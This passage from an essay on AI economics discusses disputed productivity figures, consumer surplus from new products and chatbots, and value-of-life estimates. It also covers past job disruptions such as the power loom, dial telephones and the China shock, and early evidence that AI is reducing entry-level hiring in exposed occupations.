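Economists also disagree about the productivity figures. In *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, Ma (2026) reports that Erik Brynjolfsson thinks American productivity growth doubled in 2025. He describes a J-curve, in which firms spend years reorganising around a new technology with little benefit and then begin to "harvest" the gains. Before the official figures came out, The Economist estimated growth for the same year at about 1.9%, slightly below the long-run average. *America’s Unproven Productivity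 Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, starts from a measured rate of about 2.5% and finds that the apparent technology boom disappears after adjusting for hours worked, or for how intensively firms used their existing equipment.

Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve are closer to the sceptics. They say that the recent rise in productivity growth mostly began before generative AI spread, and that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. But they expect large and lasting gains later.

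Small effects from AI in 2026 do little to settle which forecast is right. Korinek and colleagues point out that such effects fit both a future in which AI never matters much to the economy and the first years of one in which AI changes it drastically. Almost all of the difference between their three scenarios appears after 2027.

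## What are new products and longer lives worth to people?

Even a correct forecast of economic growth would not show how much better off people will be. GDP adds up what buyers pay, which is often far less than a product is worth to them. It counts longer lives only through spending on staying alive, such as doctors' bills and drugs.

### Consumer surplus

Suppose a company launches a migraine pill at $20 a month, and it is worth $200 a month to one patient, $60 to another and $25 to a third. All three buy it, so the sales add $60 a month to GDP. The patients' consumer surplus, which is what the pill is worth to them minus what they pay, is $180 + $40 + $5 = $225. If the company gave the pill away, the pill would add nothing to GDP and the surplus would rise to $285.

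Statisticians can count a product's later price cuts as a gain, but they miss the gain from its introduction because a new product, such as the telephone in its day, has no earlier price to compare. That gain can be enormous. Nathan Rothschild, then the richest man in the world, died in 1836 of an infection that $10 of antibiotics could probably cure today. The economists Philip Trammell and Charles I. Jones use his case in a paper quoted in Faster, Please!'s *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*.

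### A society with nothing but horses

In the talk *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell imagines a society whose only consumer good is the horse. The first horse changes its owner's life, but the hundredth is mostly another animal to feed. Each extra unit of consumption adds less to well-being, or utility, than the one before, which economists call diminishing marginal utility. As people in this society get more horses, their utility rises towards a ceiling but never passes it. Trammell thinks a middle-class American today is above that ceiling, because horses cannot replace antibiotics or a telephone.

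Trammell does not claim that Genghis Khan was unhappy, but he compares people of middling rank in each society because someone with far more horses than his neighbours enjoys his high rank as well as the horses.

A formula in Trammell's *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026) shows why new products keep extra income valuable. Each product adds 1 − e^(−x) to a person's utility, where *x* is the amount consumed, so no product can add more than 1. Suppose every product costs the same and someone can afford ten units in total. If there is only one product, ten units bring utility of almost 1, and doubling the person's income adds practically nothing. If there are ten products, one unit of each brings a total utility of 6.3, and doubling the person's income raises it to 8.6.

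Economists often treat new products as a problem in measuring inflation. They ask how much income a person with only the old goods would need to be as well off as someone who can buy the new ones, and correct the price index to match. Trammell objects that for some products no income would be enough, because an infinite income that could buy only horses would still be worse than a modest one today.

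This applies only to products that do something the old ones could not. A loaf of bread twice the usual size doesn't raise the ceiling, since people could always buy two loaves. Nobody knows what share of new products raises it, and Trammell's case that many do rests largely on intuition. He finds some support in how people handle money. They avoid risk as if extra money would soon stop mattering, but they save for a future in which they expect to be richer, as if it would still matter a good deal then. This behaviour makes sense if people expect better things to buy later. Trammell acknowledges that it also makes sense if people acquire expensive habits or want to keep up with their neighbours.

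### Could full automation slow measured growth?

Real GDP growth is the average growth rate of the quantity of each product, weighted by how much people spend on each. A new product can therefore make everyone better off yet lower real GDP growth, if its output then grows slowly.

In an example from Trammell (2025), *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, people at first have one product and make 2% more of it each year, so GDP grows by 2%. Then machines take over all production, and a second product appears. For 14 years, the machines become 30% more productive each year at making both products. People already have about as much of the first product as they want, so they put all the extra capacity into the second. By the end, they consume 66 units of the second product for each unit of the first.

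After that, the machines keep improving only at making the first product, whose output doubles every year. That product accounts for one sixty-seventh of spending, so GDP grows by 100% ÷ 67, or about 1.5% a year, which is slower than before automation. If the second product had never existed, GDP would be doubling every year, but people would be much worse off.

Trammell gives two reasons why new products might improve more slowly than old ones. Researchers have to divide their effort among more products, and firms learn by making things, but they make few units of a product while it is still expensive. However, machines that could do everything would also speed up the invention and production of new goods. Theory alone cannot determine which effect would be larger. Trammell gives about even odds that growth would eventually peak at more than ten times its current rate.

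Jess Riedel, replying to the example online, argues that the result comes from the assumption that people quickly tire of the first product and has little to do with automation or new products, so an economy that had always had both products could slow down in the same way. Riedel therefore thinks the past is a reasonable guide, and that very slow growth after full automation would imply something odd about what people want. Trammell agrees that the effect is closely related to Baumol's cost disease, but argues that new products could keep creating it even after machines had taken over every old task.

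Trammell calls missing consumer surplus a "measurement issue", which economists could in principle solve by asking people what each new product is worth to them. The problem of the weights would remain even then, because different people want different things and richer people spend their money differently.

### Light, share prices and chatbots

Economists have tried to measure what new products are worth. Lighting is convenient to study because physicists can measure how much light a lamp gives. Nordhaus (1994), in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, traced the cost of light back to Babylonian times. Between 1800 and 1992, the prices of what people bought to make light rose three- to fivefold. But electric lamps were so much more efficient than candles that the price of a given amount of light fell more than a hundredfold, according to *The Trouble with GDP* (2017).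 Nordhaus calculated that ordinary price indexes had overstated the rise in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600.

He also calculated how many hours people had to work for their light. Our Stone Age ancestors worked 58 hours, mostly gathering wood, for 1,000 lumen-hours, which is about 70 minutes of light from a 60-watt incandescent bulb. By 1800 it took about five hours, according to HumanProgress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now*.

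The fall in the price of light overstates how much better off people are, because nobody wants a thousand times as much light. Most new products also have no unit like the lumen for comparing them with older ones. A smartphone replaces a camera and a map, but it also does things that no earlier object did.

*New Products*, by Mukherjee, Pellegrino and colleagues, uses share prices to value a wider range of goods. They collected American companies' announcements of new products from 2002 to 2021, leaving out any that came within a day of other major news such as earnings reports. They took a rise in a company's shares when it announced a product as investors' estimate of the future profits. They then used a model of competition to estimate how much rivals would lose and how much customers would gain. The model determines which firms compete by comparing the product descriptions in their annual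 filings.

In that draft, each year's new products raise welfare by the equivalent of 0.15% to 0.20% of American GDP, and about 60% of the gain goes to companies. If the gains lasted, ten years of new products would be worth 1.5% to 2% of GDP a year. But the figures vary considerably between drafts. Another version of *New Products* gives 0.2% to 0.4%, and a third gives 0.9% to 2.2%, with only 39% going to companies, so the study is more useful for its method than for its numbers. It also assumes that the new products in a single year are mostly improved versions of old ones, which leaves out much of what Trammell has in mind.

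The most direct approach is to ask people. For *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues surveyed American users of AI chatbots in July 2025 and March 2026. They asked each person whether they would give up all such tools for a month in exchange for a sum chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The researchers estimated what the tools were worth to users from the share who accepted each amount.

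| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value per user, per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Value to the median user, per month | about $3 | about $11 |
| Adult users in the US | 99 million | 115 million |
| Total consumer surplus, per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The total had reached $183 billion by July 2026, according to *What is generative AI worth?*, the same team's update from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. That is a little over half a percent of American GDP. The increase since March came from new users, as the average value per user fell slightly.

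These totals are much less certain than they look. Half of users would have given up their chatbots for about $11 a month, while 12% refused even $500. That 12% accounts for at least $60 of the $124.50 average, or about half of the estimated surplus. The researchers capped each person's value at $500, so the total is too low if those people meant what they said. But the question was hypothetical, so people lost no money by refusing. *GDP-B*, an earlier study of Facebook and smartphone cameras by Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, used experiments that gave people a real reason to answer truthfully.

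Customers seem to be getting most of the benefit from chatbots so far. Consumers worldwide spent about $14 billion on them in 2025, far less than the consumer surplus in the United States alone. Three-quarters of the users surveyed in 2026 had no paid subscription. Companies may keep a larger share of the benefit if free versions get worse or there are fewer competitors.

### What a year of life is worth

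Economists estimate the value of longer lives from what people will give up to be slightly safer. Suppose workers want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job that kills one more worker in every 10,000 each year. Every year, 10,000 such workers would receive $10 million in extra pay and one more of them would die, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This doesn't mean that any of them would agree to die for that sum.

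The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at $13.7 million. Spread over 40 remaining years of life, that is about $340,000 a year, or roughly four times American output per person. *Population and Welfare* (Adhami, Bils and colleagues, 2025) puts the value of a year of life at nearly three years' consumption, averaged across countries since 1960.

The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Rethinking the Value of Life* argues that this method cannot distinguish a statistical life from the life of an identifiable person, may neglect future generations, and ignores what money spent on safety could have earned elsewhere. Workers may also misjudge how dangerous their jobs are.

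Hall and Jones (2007) use this idea to ask why Americans spend a growing share of their income on health. They argue that people get less and less from extra consumption, while extra years of life don't lose their value in the same way. Someone with two cars gains little from a third but would still value another year of life.

The dollar value of a year of life is

*u*(*c*) / *u*′(*c*)

Here *c* is consumption, *u*(*c*) is the utility of a year lived at that level, and *u*′(*c*) is the extra utility from one more dollar. As people get richer, a year becomes a little more enjoyable and an extra dollar matters less, so the ratio rises.

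Economists often assume logarithmic utility, which means that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to utility. An extra dollar is then worth 1/*c*, so the value of a year, counted in years of consumption, is simply *u*(*c*). If a year of life is worth 5 years' consumption today, at ten times the income it is worth

5 + ln 10 ≈ 7.3

years of the new, larger consumption. For someone who consumes $50,000 a year, the value of a year of life would rise from $250,000 to about $3.65 million.

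In an earlier version of the paper, *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, Hall and Jones (2004) estimate that the value of extra consumption falls faster than that. At ten times the consumption, an extra dollar would be worth about a fiftieth as much, compared with a tenth under logarithmic utility. The table uses the figures from their simplest model.

| Consumption | Value of a year of life, logarithmic utility | Value of a year of life, Hall and Jones's estimate |
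|---|---|---|
| Today's | 5 years' consumption | 4.2 years' consumption |
| Twice today's | 5.7 | 7.7 |
| Ten times today's | 7.3 | 27 |

This would explain why health care's share of American spending rose from 5.2% in 1950 to 15.4% in 2000. Hall and Jones projected that it would reach 33% by the middle of this century, and they considered that a sensible way to spend the money. But care also gets more expensive as wages rise, and insurance encourages people to use more of it. Hall and Jones deliberately left the details of insurance out of their model, so the spending figures alone cannot show that their explanation is right.

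Direct evidence on whether richer people value life more, relative to consumption, is mixed. The figures in both columns hold only if the value of life rises more than 1% for every 1% rise in income. Surveys of the research put the increase at 0.7% to 1.5%, and one estimate is only 0.5% to 0.6%. If the low figures are right, the value of a year of life would rise in dollars but fall as a multiple of consumption.

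### Curing diseases and slowing ageing

In *The Value of Health and Longevity*, Murphy and Topel (2006) estimated that gains in life expectancy between 1970 and 2000 added about $3.2 trillion a year to American national wealth, half of it from progress against heart disease. Including the benefits to future generations of Americans, they valued a permanent 1% cut in cancer deaths at nearly $500 billion and a complete cure at about $50 trillion. On the same basis, the 95% fall in cancer deaths that Amodei forecasts would be worth more than $45 trillion.

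Curing one disease is worth less than it might seem, because survivors soon face other diseases. A man of 80 who is cured of lung cancer still has an 80-year-old's risk of a stroke or dementia. Slowing ageing would postpone most of these diseases together, and the extra years would be healthier. Andrew Scott, Martin Ellison and David Sinclair estimated in *The economic value of targeting aging* (2021) that slowing ageing enough to add one year to American life expectancy would be worth $38 trillion, and ten years $367 trillion. They also found that each improvement in how people age makes the next one more valuable. Sinclair, a biologist, has founded companies working on ageing.

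No one could collect these sums, since $367 trillion is more than ten times what the United States produces in a year. They are estimates of what the extra years would be worth to many people over long lives, based on the prices people put on small changes in risk. A worker who wants $1,000 to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of death does not have $10 million to pay to avoid certain death. The figures are better for ranking possible advances than for setting a research budget.

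### Measuring well-being through the value of life

Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, propose using the value of a statistical life to measure overall living standards. What people will pay to avoid a small risk of death depends on how much they enjoy everything they would lose, including new products, clean air and political freedom, so economists would not need to put a price on each of these.

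The value of a statistical life equals the utility of a person's remaining life divided by the utility of an extra dollar. It can therefore rise because life has got better or because a dollar has come to matter less. Interest rates help to separate the two. If people will lend money at 5%, and would want 1% just for waiting, then they must expect a dollar to lose about 4% of its worth to them each year. The formula is

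growth in lifetime utility = growth in the value of a statistical life + rate of impatience − interest rate

Trammell and Jones use 6.0%, 1% and 4.7% to estimate that the utility of an American life grew 2.3% a year from 1940 to 2024, which makes it about seven times as high by the end of the period. A second way of estimating the value of life gives a fivefold rise. The usual method, which applies a fixed utility formula to consumption, gives only a doubling. Trammell and Jones suggest that new and better products explain the gap.

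The idea is attractive, but the result depends heavily on the inputs. An interest rate four percentage points above the rate on short-term government debt would turn the gain into a fall of more than half. In the main calculation, utility also falls by about 0.5% a year after 1980, so all of the net gain comes from the 40 years before. The part of the series since 1980 joins old estimates from census data to a recent government figure, which may account for some of the fall. People may also have become more afraid of death for other reasons, such as a loss of belief in heaven, which would raise the measure even if life had got no better.

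### How new products change the comparison

If we treat utility as the enjoyment of each year multiplied by the number of years, we can compare income directly with longevity. For someone who lives 80 years, with logarithmic utility and a year of life worth 5 years' consumption, doubling consumption is worth as much as 11 extra years in equally good health, and a tenfold increase is worth 37. Consumption would have to rise about 150-fold to match a doubling of lifespan.

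Hall and Jones's estimates favour medicine even more. A tenfold rise in consumption would be worth about 22 extra years of life, and no rise, however large, could be worth more than 27. On those figures, a society that was already rich should care more about drugs against ageing than about further growth. *Life and Growth* (Jones, 2016) similarly argues that as the value of life rises, a society may come to value safety above faster growth.

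These calculations assume that a richer person gets more of the same kinds of things. In Trammell's model, if the range of products grows as fast as income, people spend the same amount on each product but have more products. Ten times the income with ten times the products would make each year of life ten times as enjoyable, which is worth far more than a doubled lifespan. A year of life would still be worth 5 years' consumption, instead of rising to 7.3 or 27. If the range of products grew faster than income, the figure would fall below 5.

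Growth has tended to raise people's concern for health and safety, but Trammell concludes in *Utility Growth and the VSL* that we have less reason than economists usually suppose to expect this to continue. New products could even make extra money so useful that the value of a statistical life fell.

The tenfold case is extreme because many new products mostly replace old ones. But the measured values of medicine and goods may be closer than the trillion-dollar figures suggest. Chatbots' yearly surplus rose by $67 billion between July 2025 and July 2026. If that increase lasted forever, it would be worth about $2.2 trillion at a 3% interest rate. Murphy and Topel's figure of $3.2 trillion is also the lasting value of one year's progress. It would be considerably higher in today's prices, though, and unlike the chatbot estimate, it does not depend on survey answers about what people would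 do.

Some of the most valuable new products are medicines, as Rothschild's death shows, so Trammell's argument applies to drugs as well as gadgets. Better products also give people more reason to want extra years. This might not show up in the dollar figures, because a person with many new things to buy might pay a smaller share of income for another year of life even though they would enjoy that year more than before.

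## What did past technological change cost the people who lived through it?

Estimates like these add up gains across a whole population and several decades, but in earlier periods of fast change many people did far worse than the average, and some never recovered. The best evidence comes from Britain's Industrial Revolution, the automation of American telephone exchanges between the world wars, and the rise in Chinese imports after 2000. The imports were a trade shock, but they eliminated jobs about as quickly as a new machine might.

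### Engels' pause

In 1845 Friedrich Engels described English industrialists growing rich while their workers stayed poor. The economic historian Robert Allen thinks Engels was largely right about the preceding decades. In *Engels' pause* (2009), Allen estimates that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage (pay adjusted for prices) rose by only 12%.

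| Period | Output per worker, growth a year | Real wage, growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Wages then caught up, rising by 123% between 1840 and 1900 while output per worker rose by 90%. From 1780 to 1900, output per worker grew about 2.8-fold and wages about 2.5-fold, so workers eventually received most of the gain. But someone who started work at 15 in 1780 would have been 75 by 1840, when wages began to catch up.

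During the pause the extra income went to owners of capital, whose share of national income rose from about 20% to more than 40%. In Allen's model, the new methods acted much like a sudden increase in the number of workers, who all needed mills, machines, houses and railways. Capital was scarce, so its owners earned more from it. They invested part of their profits, and by the middle of the century there was enough capital for wages to rise along with output. If Allen removes population growth from the model, the pause disappears, because there are fewer new workers to equip. But population growth cannot be the whole explanation, since it was just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising.

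Historians disagree about how bad the pause was. Gregory Clark argues that wages grew faster than Allen thinks and output more slowly, which would make workers the main winners. Allen replies that some of Clark's changes to the price index made the index worse, and that wages pause even in Clark's figures, though less sharply. Others blame bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846. Allen's model produces a pause without any of these, which suggests they were not necessary for it, though they could have made it deeper.

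Nicholas Crafts, whose estimates of output Allen used, argues in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* that labour's share of national income changed little. Pay roughly kept up with the value of what workers made, he argues, but the things they bought became more expensive relative to what they made. If so, machinery was less to blame for slow real wage growth, though the cause would have made little difference to a family that could afford no more in 1830 than in 1800.

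The exact dates are also uncertain. Crafts estimated output for only five years between 1760 and 1860, and Allen filled in the rest by assuming smooth change between them.

### Health in the new cities

Wages don't measure the danger of living in a crowded industrial town. Allen writes that builders put up the new cities cheaply because capital was short. In 1842 the reformer Edwin Chadwick reported that the average age at death in labourers' families was 17 in Manchester and 38 in rural Rutland. His comparison exaggerates the gap, because fast-growing cities had a larger share of small children, who died in large numbers everywhere. But the cities were undoubtedly much deadlier than the countryside.

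Historians dispute whether industrial towns became deadlier. In 1998 Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated that life expectancy at birth in the largest provincial cities fell from about 35 years in the 1820s to 29 in the 1830s, and did not clearly pass its earlier level until the 1870s. Romola Davenport found in 2020 that death rates among young children rose in the 1830s in many kinds of place, including rural ones, and that the rise matched a more dangerous wave of scarlet fever. If she is right, industrial towns were not the main cause of the increase. Even so, a family that moved from a village to Manchester for better pay faced a much higher chance of losing a child.

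### Handloom weavers

National averages also hide what happened within a single trade. Around 1770, a man weaving cloth at home on a handloom earned about 70% as much as a building labourer. Spinning machines then filled the market with cheap yarn, and merchants needed many more weavers. Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, calls 1793 to 1817 the weavers' golden age, when they earned two or three times as much as a labourer.

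The spinning machines that made weavers prosperous had already put hand spinners out of work. Most women in England had spun yarn at home. Without the wife's earnings, farm labourers' families had to replace bread and beef with potatoes and porridge.

The weavers' high pay also gave inventors a reason to replace them. The first commercially successful power loom, patented in 1802, averaged 35 passes of the shuttle a minute, while a good handloom weaver averaged 65. Mill owners could still profit from it because they ran it 12 to 14 hours a day and hired women, whom they paid less. Allen calculates that if weavers had earned only what they did before the boom, the power loom would have needed about 70 passes a minute to compete, a speed engineers did not reach until around 1820.

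| Year | Share of cotton cloth from power looms | Power looms | Handloom weavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1812 | 1% | 2,400 | 208,000 |
| 1820 | 10% | about 14,000 | 240,000 |
| 1832 | 55% | 100,000 | 227,000 |
| 1845 | 95% | 225,000 | 60,000 |
| 1860 | 100% | 400,000 | 10,000 |

Handloom weavers' pay collapsed in the 1820s, well before most of them left the trade. A weaver earned what was left of the cloth's price after the yarn and the merchant's costs, so his pay fell each time the mills brought the price down. There were still 227,000 handloom weavers in 1832. By the middle of the century, a building labourer earned three to four times as much as a handloom weaver.

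Measuring from the golden age makes the weavers' fall in pay look larger, since their high pay was partly a windfall from a temporary shortage of weavers. But they still ended up much worse off, compared with labourers, than they had been in 1770. The trade took about forty years to disappear, but that didn't protect them, because the work stopped paying a decent living within about ten.

### Telephone operators

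In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for young American women. An operator connected each call by plugging wires into a board. Between 1920 and 1940, the telephone company AT&T installed dial equipment that let callers connect their own calls, replacing most local operators in more than half of the national network.

Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) could measure the effects of dial service because AT&T converted one city at a time. Lawrence, Massachusetts, for example, got dial service in 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, did not get it until 1939. *Answering the Call of Automation* covers 2,846 cities of up to 100,000 people, of which 261 converted by 1940. To follow women whose surnames changed at marriage, Feigenbaum and Gross matched census records to family trees on the genealogy site FamilySearch.

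Women who were telephone operators when their city converted to dial service were about 8 percentage points less likely to be operators ten years later than those in cities that did not convert, a reduction of about a third. Operators over 25 were affected most, and were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Operators of any age who still had jobs were in occupations that typically paid about 5% less.

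These average losses are moderate partly because many young women in the 1920s left work when they married, whether or not a machine replaced them. Women who wanted a career had more to lose, since few other jobs offered them one. A 1933 government report on 78 displaced operators in two cities found that 51 had new jobs a year later, but many had been unemployed in between and were earning less.

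The next group of young women did better. The number of young operators fell by 50% to 80% after a city converted, which removed about 2% of the jobs that young women held, but the share of young women in work did not measurably change. For every 100 who worked, about 1.5 fewer were operators, 0.8 more worked in restaurants and 0.5 more were typists or secretaries. Most of the growth in typing and secretarial work was in local industries that had not employed such workers before. Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for women who would once have gone to the telephone company.

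The result for the next group of young women is less certain than it sounds. The margin of error on the share of them working is about 0.8 percentage points either way, slightly more than the share who lost the chance of an operator's job. Feigenbaum and Gross therefore cannot quite rule out that employment fell by the full number of lost operator jobs. They also cannot rule out a 10% change in wages. Employment among young women did fall after the conversion in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest. Manufacturing cities also seem to have adjusted less well, probably because factories mostly hired men.

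Telephone customers gained little at first. AT&T often used the cost of the new equipment to ask regulators for higher rates.

### The China shock

China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and its exports of clothes, furniture, toys and electronics grew rapidly. Economists had expected American workers who lost factory jobs to move to other industries or regions. *The China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2016) reported that the adjustment had been "remarkably slow".

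In *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) used tax and census records to follow the same workers from 2000 to 2019. They compared regions by how much their industries competed with Chinese imports. They used the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries to separate China's rise from changes in American demand. The table shows how a region with exposure one standard deviation above average differed from an average one, per 100 people of working age in 2000.

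| | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | 0.8 fewer | 1.4 fewer |
| Other jobs | 0.5 more | 3.5 more |
| All jobs | 0.3 fewer | 2.1 more |

About one in seven manufacturing jobs had disappeared by 2019. Other jobs eventually more than replaced them, but the population grew even faster, so the share of adults in work was about one percentage point lower than in an average region.

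When employment recovered, few former factory workers moved into the new jobs, which went largely to people who had been children in 2000 and immigrants taking their first American job. More than half of the new jobs were in health care and education, and many of the rest were in shops and restaurants. Women got almost three-quarters of the overall increase. On average, the former factory workers never made up their losses. They were also less likely than similar workers elsewhere to take a job in another region, the opposite of what economists had predicted.

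Workers who started on low pay lost the most. The best-paid third of factory workers also lost jobs in the first decade, but by 2019 they were nearly as likely to be working as their counterparts in less exposed regions.

Other researchers have linked the China trade shock to more crime, more child poverty and more deaths tied to risky behaviour. Local governments collected less tax and cut services. Equitable Growth's *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* discusses how such experiences may have contributed to the rise of right-wing populism.

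The main criticism of these studies is that comparing regions shows that some did worse than others, but not whether the country as a whole lost. Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro (2019) modeled the whole American economy and estimated that the shock removed about 550,000 manufacturing jobs by 2007, or 16% of the decline over that period, but that the country gained overall. Their model relies on people moving between regions, and Autor and colleagues find that people mostly did not move. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2024 that about 40% of the lost manufacturing jobs were at workplaces that had stayed open and switched to services such as research or wholesaling. Regions with many educated workers adjusted much better than others.

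Consumers everywhere benefited from lower prices. Some countries also avoided most of the losses. Germany and Switzerland sold much more to China, and Japanese regions that competed with Chinese imports gained jobs, partly because firms there could buy cheaper parts.

### Who lost, and who gained later

| Change | Main losers | How long the losses lasted | Who benefited from the recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
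| Power looms | Men weaving at home | Usually the rest of their working lives | Women in the mills, then later generations |
| Dial telephones | Operators, especially those over 25 | At least ten years | Younger women entering work |
| Chinese imports | Factory workers, especially the low-paid | At least 19 years | Young people, immigrants and graduates |

In all of these cases, the people who lost most had years of experience in one kind of work, and the people who gained later were mostly new to working life, so a local economy can recover while its older residents don't. An unemployment rate measured ten years after the change would not reflect much of the harm, because it covers only current residents and leaves out those who have given up looking for work.

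How easily people adjusted depended on their age, on whether nearby employers wanted workers like them, and on the strength of the wider economy. The dial telephone did little damage to young women's employment in most cities, but it did more where the Depression had destroyed other jobs. High-paid factory workers fared better than low-paid ones, which suggests that savings and education helped too, although the high earners may also have worked in stronger firms.

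The gains from cheaper goods were spread much more thinly than the losses. Everyone who bought a shirt saved a little money because of the power loom or Chinese imports, but for people who had lost their jobs, those savings were very small compared with their lost wages.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Each of these changes affected a narrow range of jobs. Telephone operators held about 2% of women's jobs in 1920. In a 2020 working paper, Feigenbaum and Gross compare this with the shares of American workers who were cashiers (2.3%), office clerks (1.9%) and customer service representatives (1.7%) in 2017. More than 90% of the factory jobs lost to the China shock were in industries that employed under 5% of American workers. By contrast, Jones and Tonetti assume that about half of all pay goes to work a person could do remotely on a computer.

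The breadth of a technology's effects matters because displaced workers need other jobs to move into. Women who could no longer become telephone operators became typists and waitresses. A translator who loses her clients to AI might look for work in editing or customer support, but the same models can do much of that work too. Physical and personal work would be the main alternative until robots improved.

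Young people may also find it harder to adapt than they did in the past. They did well then partly because they could see which jobs had gone and choose others that lasted. If AI took over a new set of tasks every few years, someone might finish training for a job just as it disappeared.

Feigenbaum and Gross are more hopeful. Dial equipment eliminated operators' jobs in a city almost overnight, but in 2024 they expected most modern automation to take longer, which would give people time to prepare. Their paper *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* explains that AT&T needed nearly a century to automate call switching because operators' work was tied to almost everything else the company did. Many office jobs are tied to other work in the same way. But AT&T also had to install machinery in every exchange, whereas a firm can give new software to all its offices on the same day.

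In Allen's account of Engels' pause, wages recovered because investors built more mills and machines, which needed people to run them. As long as some essential tasks need people, the same could happen with AI, perhaps sooner, since faster growth would leave more money to invest. But if machines could do every task, owners could keep adding them without needing more workers, and nothing in the British experience suggests that wages would catch up.

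Faster growth would make it easier to compensate people who lose out. Suppose a new technology halves the pay of one worker in ten. Pay is about two-thirds of national income, so replacing all the lost earnings would cost about 3.3% of national income. That would have used up more than five years of growth in output per worker in Britain between 1800 and 1830. It would take under two years of growth at today's 2% a year, and about four months at 10%, though faster growth would probably also displace more people. Governments that can afford compensation may still not provide enough of it. The United States was one of the world's richest countries throughout the China shock, yet the factory workers it displaced still had not fully recovered by 2019.

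## What disruption is AI causing, and what might faster change add?

AI has not yet hurt any large group of workers the way the power loom hurt the weavers. Four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, American unemployment is low, and employment in the jobs AI does best is still growing. Economists do see a warning sign in the figures for people in their early twenties, but they disagree about how much of it to attribute to AI. Amodei and others forecast a far larger upheaval, with mass unemployment and a few people holding most of the power.

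### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month through June 2026, using records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, an estimate of how many of a job's tasks a language model could do or speed up. Exposure is high for software developers and low for construction workers.

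Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Total employment grew by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with 6% across the whole sample.

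The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. Firms did not dismiss more of them, and starting pay hardly changed. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where, according to Anthropic's records of Claude use, people mostly ask AI to do tasks for them. It held steady or grew in occupations where people mostly use AI to help them work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace textbook knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, more easily than judgement learned on the job.

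Most of the young people who missed out on these jobs seem to have found others. Total employment in this age group fell by only 1.9%, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss. Something similar happened to young women after telephone companies stopped hiring operators.

### Is AI the cause?

The timing makes it hard to tell whether AI caused the fall in entry-level hiring. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and firms that pay more to borrow usually hire less. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, accept that higher rates reduced employment overall but doubt that they explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more in jobs exposed to AI. The jobs most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. But the measure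 of sensitivity dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss some of the effect on office jobs.

Remote work is another possible explanation, since new graduates are harder to train over video calls. Disrupted education may be another, because the pandemic interrupted the schooling of people now in their early twenties. The table shows how much faster young people's employment grew in the least exposed fifth of occupations than in the most exposed fifth, after allowing for each of these explanations. It uses firms that were in the ADP sample from 2018 onwards.

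| After allowing for | Gap, in percentage points | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 | ± 7 |
| Interest rates | 18 | ± 8 |
| Remote work | 15 | ± 9 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | 9 | ± 10 |
| All three | 8 | ± 11 |

Adjusting for education halves the gap, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. It is hard to know whether this adjustment is right. If AI replaces what colleges teach, comparing only jobs with similar shares of graduates misses part of AI's effect. But if graduates learned less during the pandemic, the adjusted figure is better.

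Jobs exposed to AI had also boomed during the pandemic. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed ones up to mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. Roughly 13 points of that fall reversed the boom. The end of the boom cannot easily explain the other 17, because relative employment kept falling for more than three years after returning to its old level.

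The ADP sample is also weighted towards larger firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a gap of only 2 points between 2022 and 2024 in the American Community Survey, a large household survey, compared with 13 in the ADP data. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing much faster in exposed jobs than in others. Some people who would once have joined a bank may now work in a hospital's office, though changes in how the Census Bureau weighted the survey could explain part of the difference.

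### Why other studies disagree

Some European evidence resembles the American payroll data. Bertheau (2026), in *L’IA ne licencie pas (encore) les jeunes*, reports that since late 2022 French employers have hired 28.3% fewer people aged 21 to 29 on permanent contracts in the most exposed jobs, and 7.5% fewer in the least exposed. In Germany, the ifo Institute found that the number of people aged 20 to 24 working full-time in highly exposed occupations fell 14%, from about 279,000 to 239,000 (Infobae, *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada*, 2026). Employment across all ages in the most exposed German occupations rose 1.8%.

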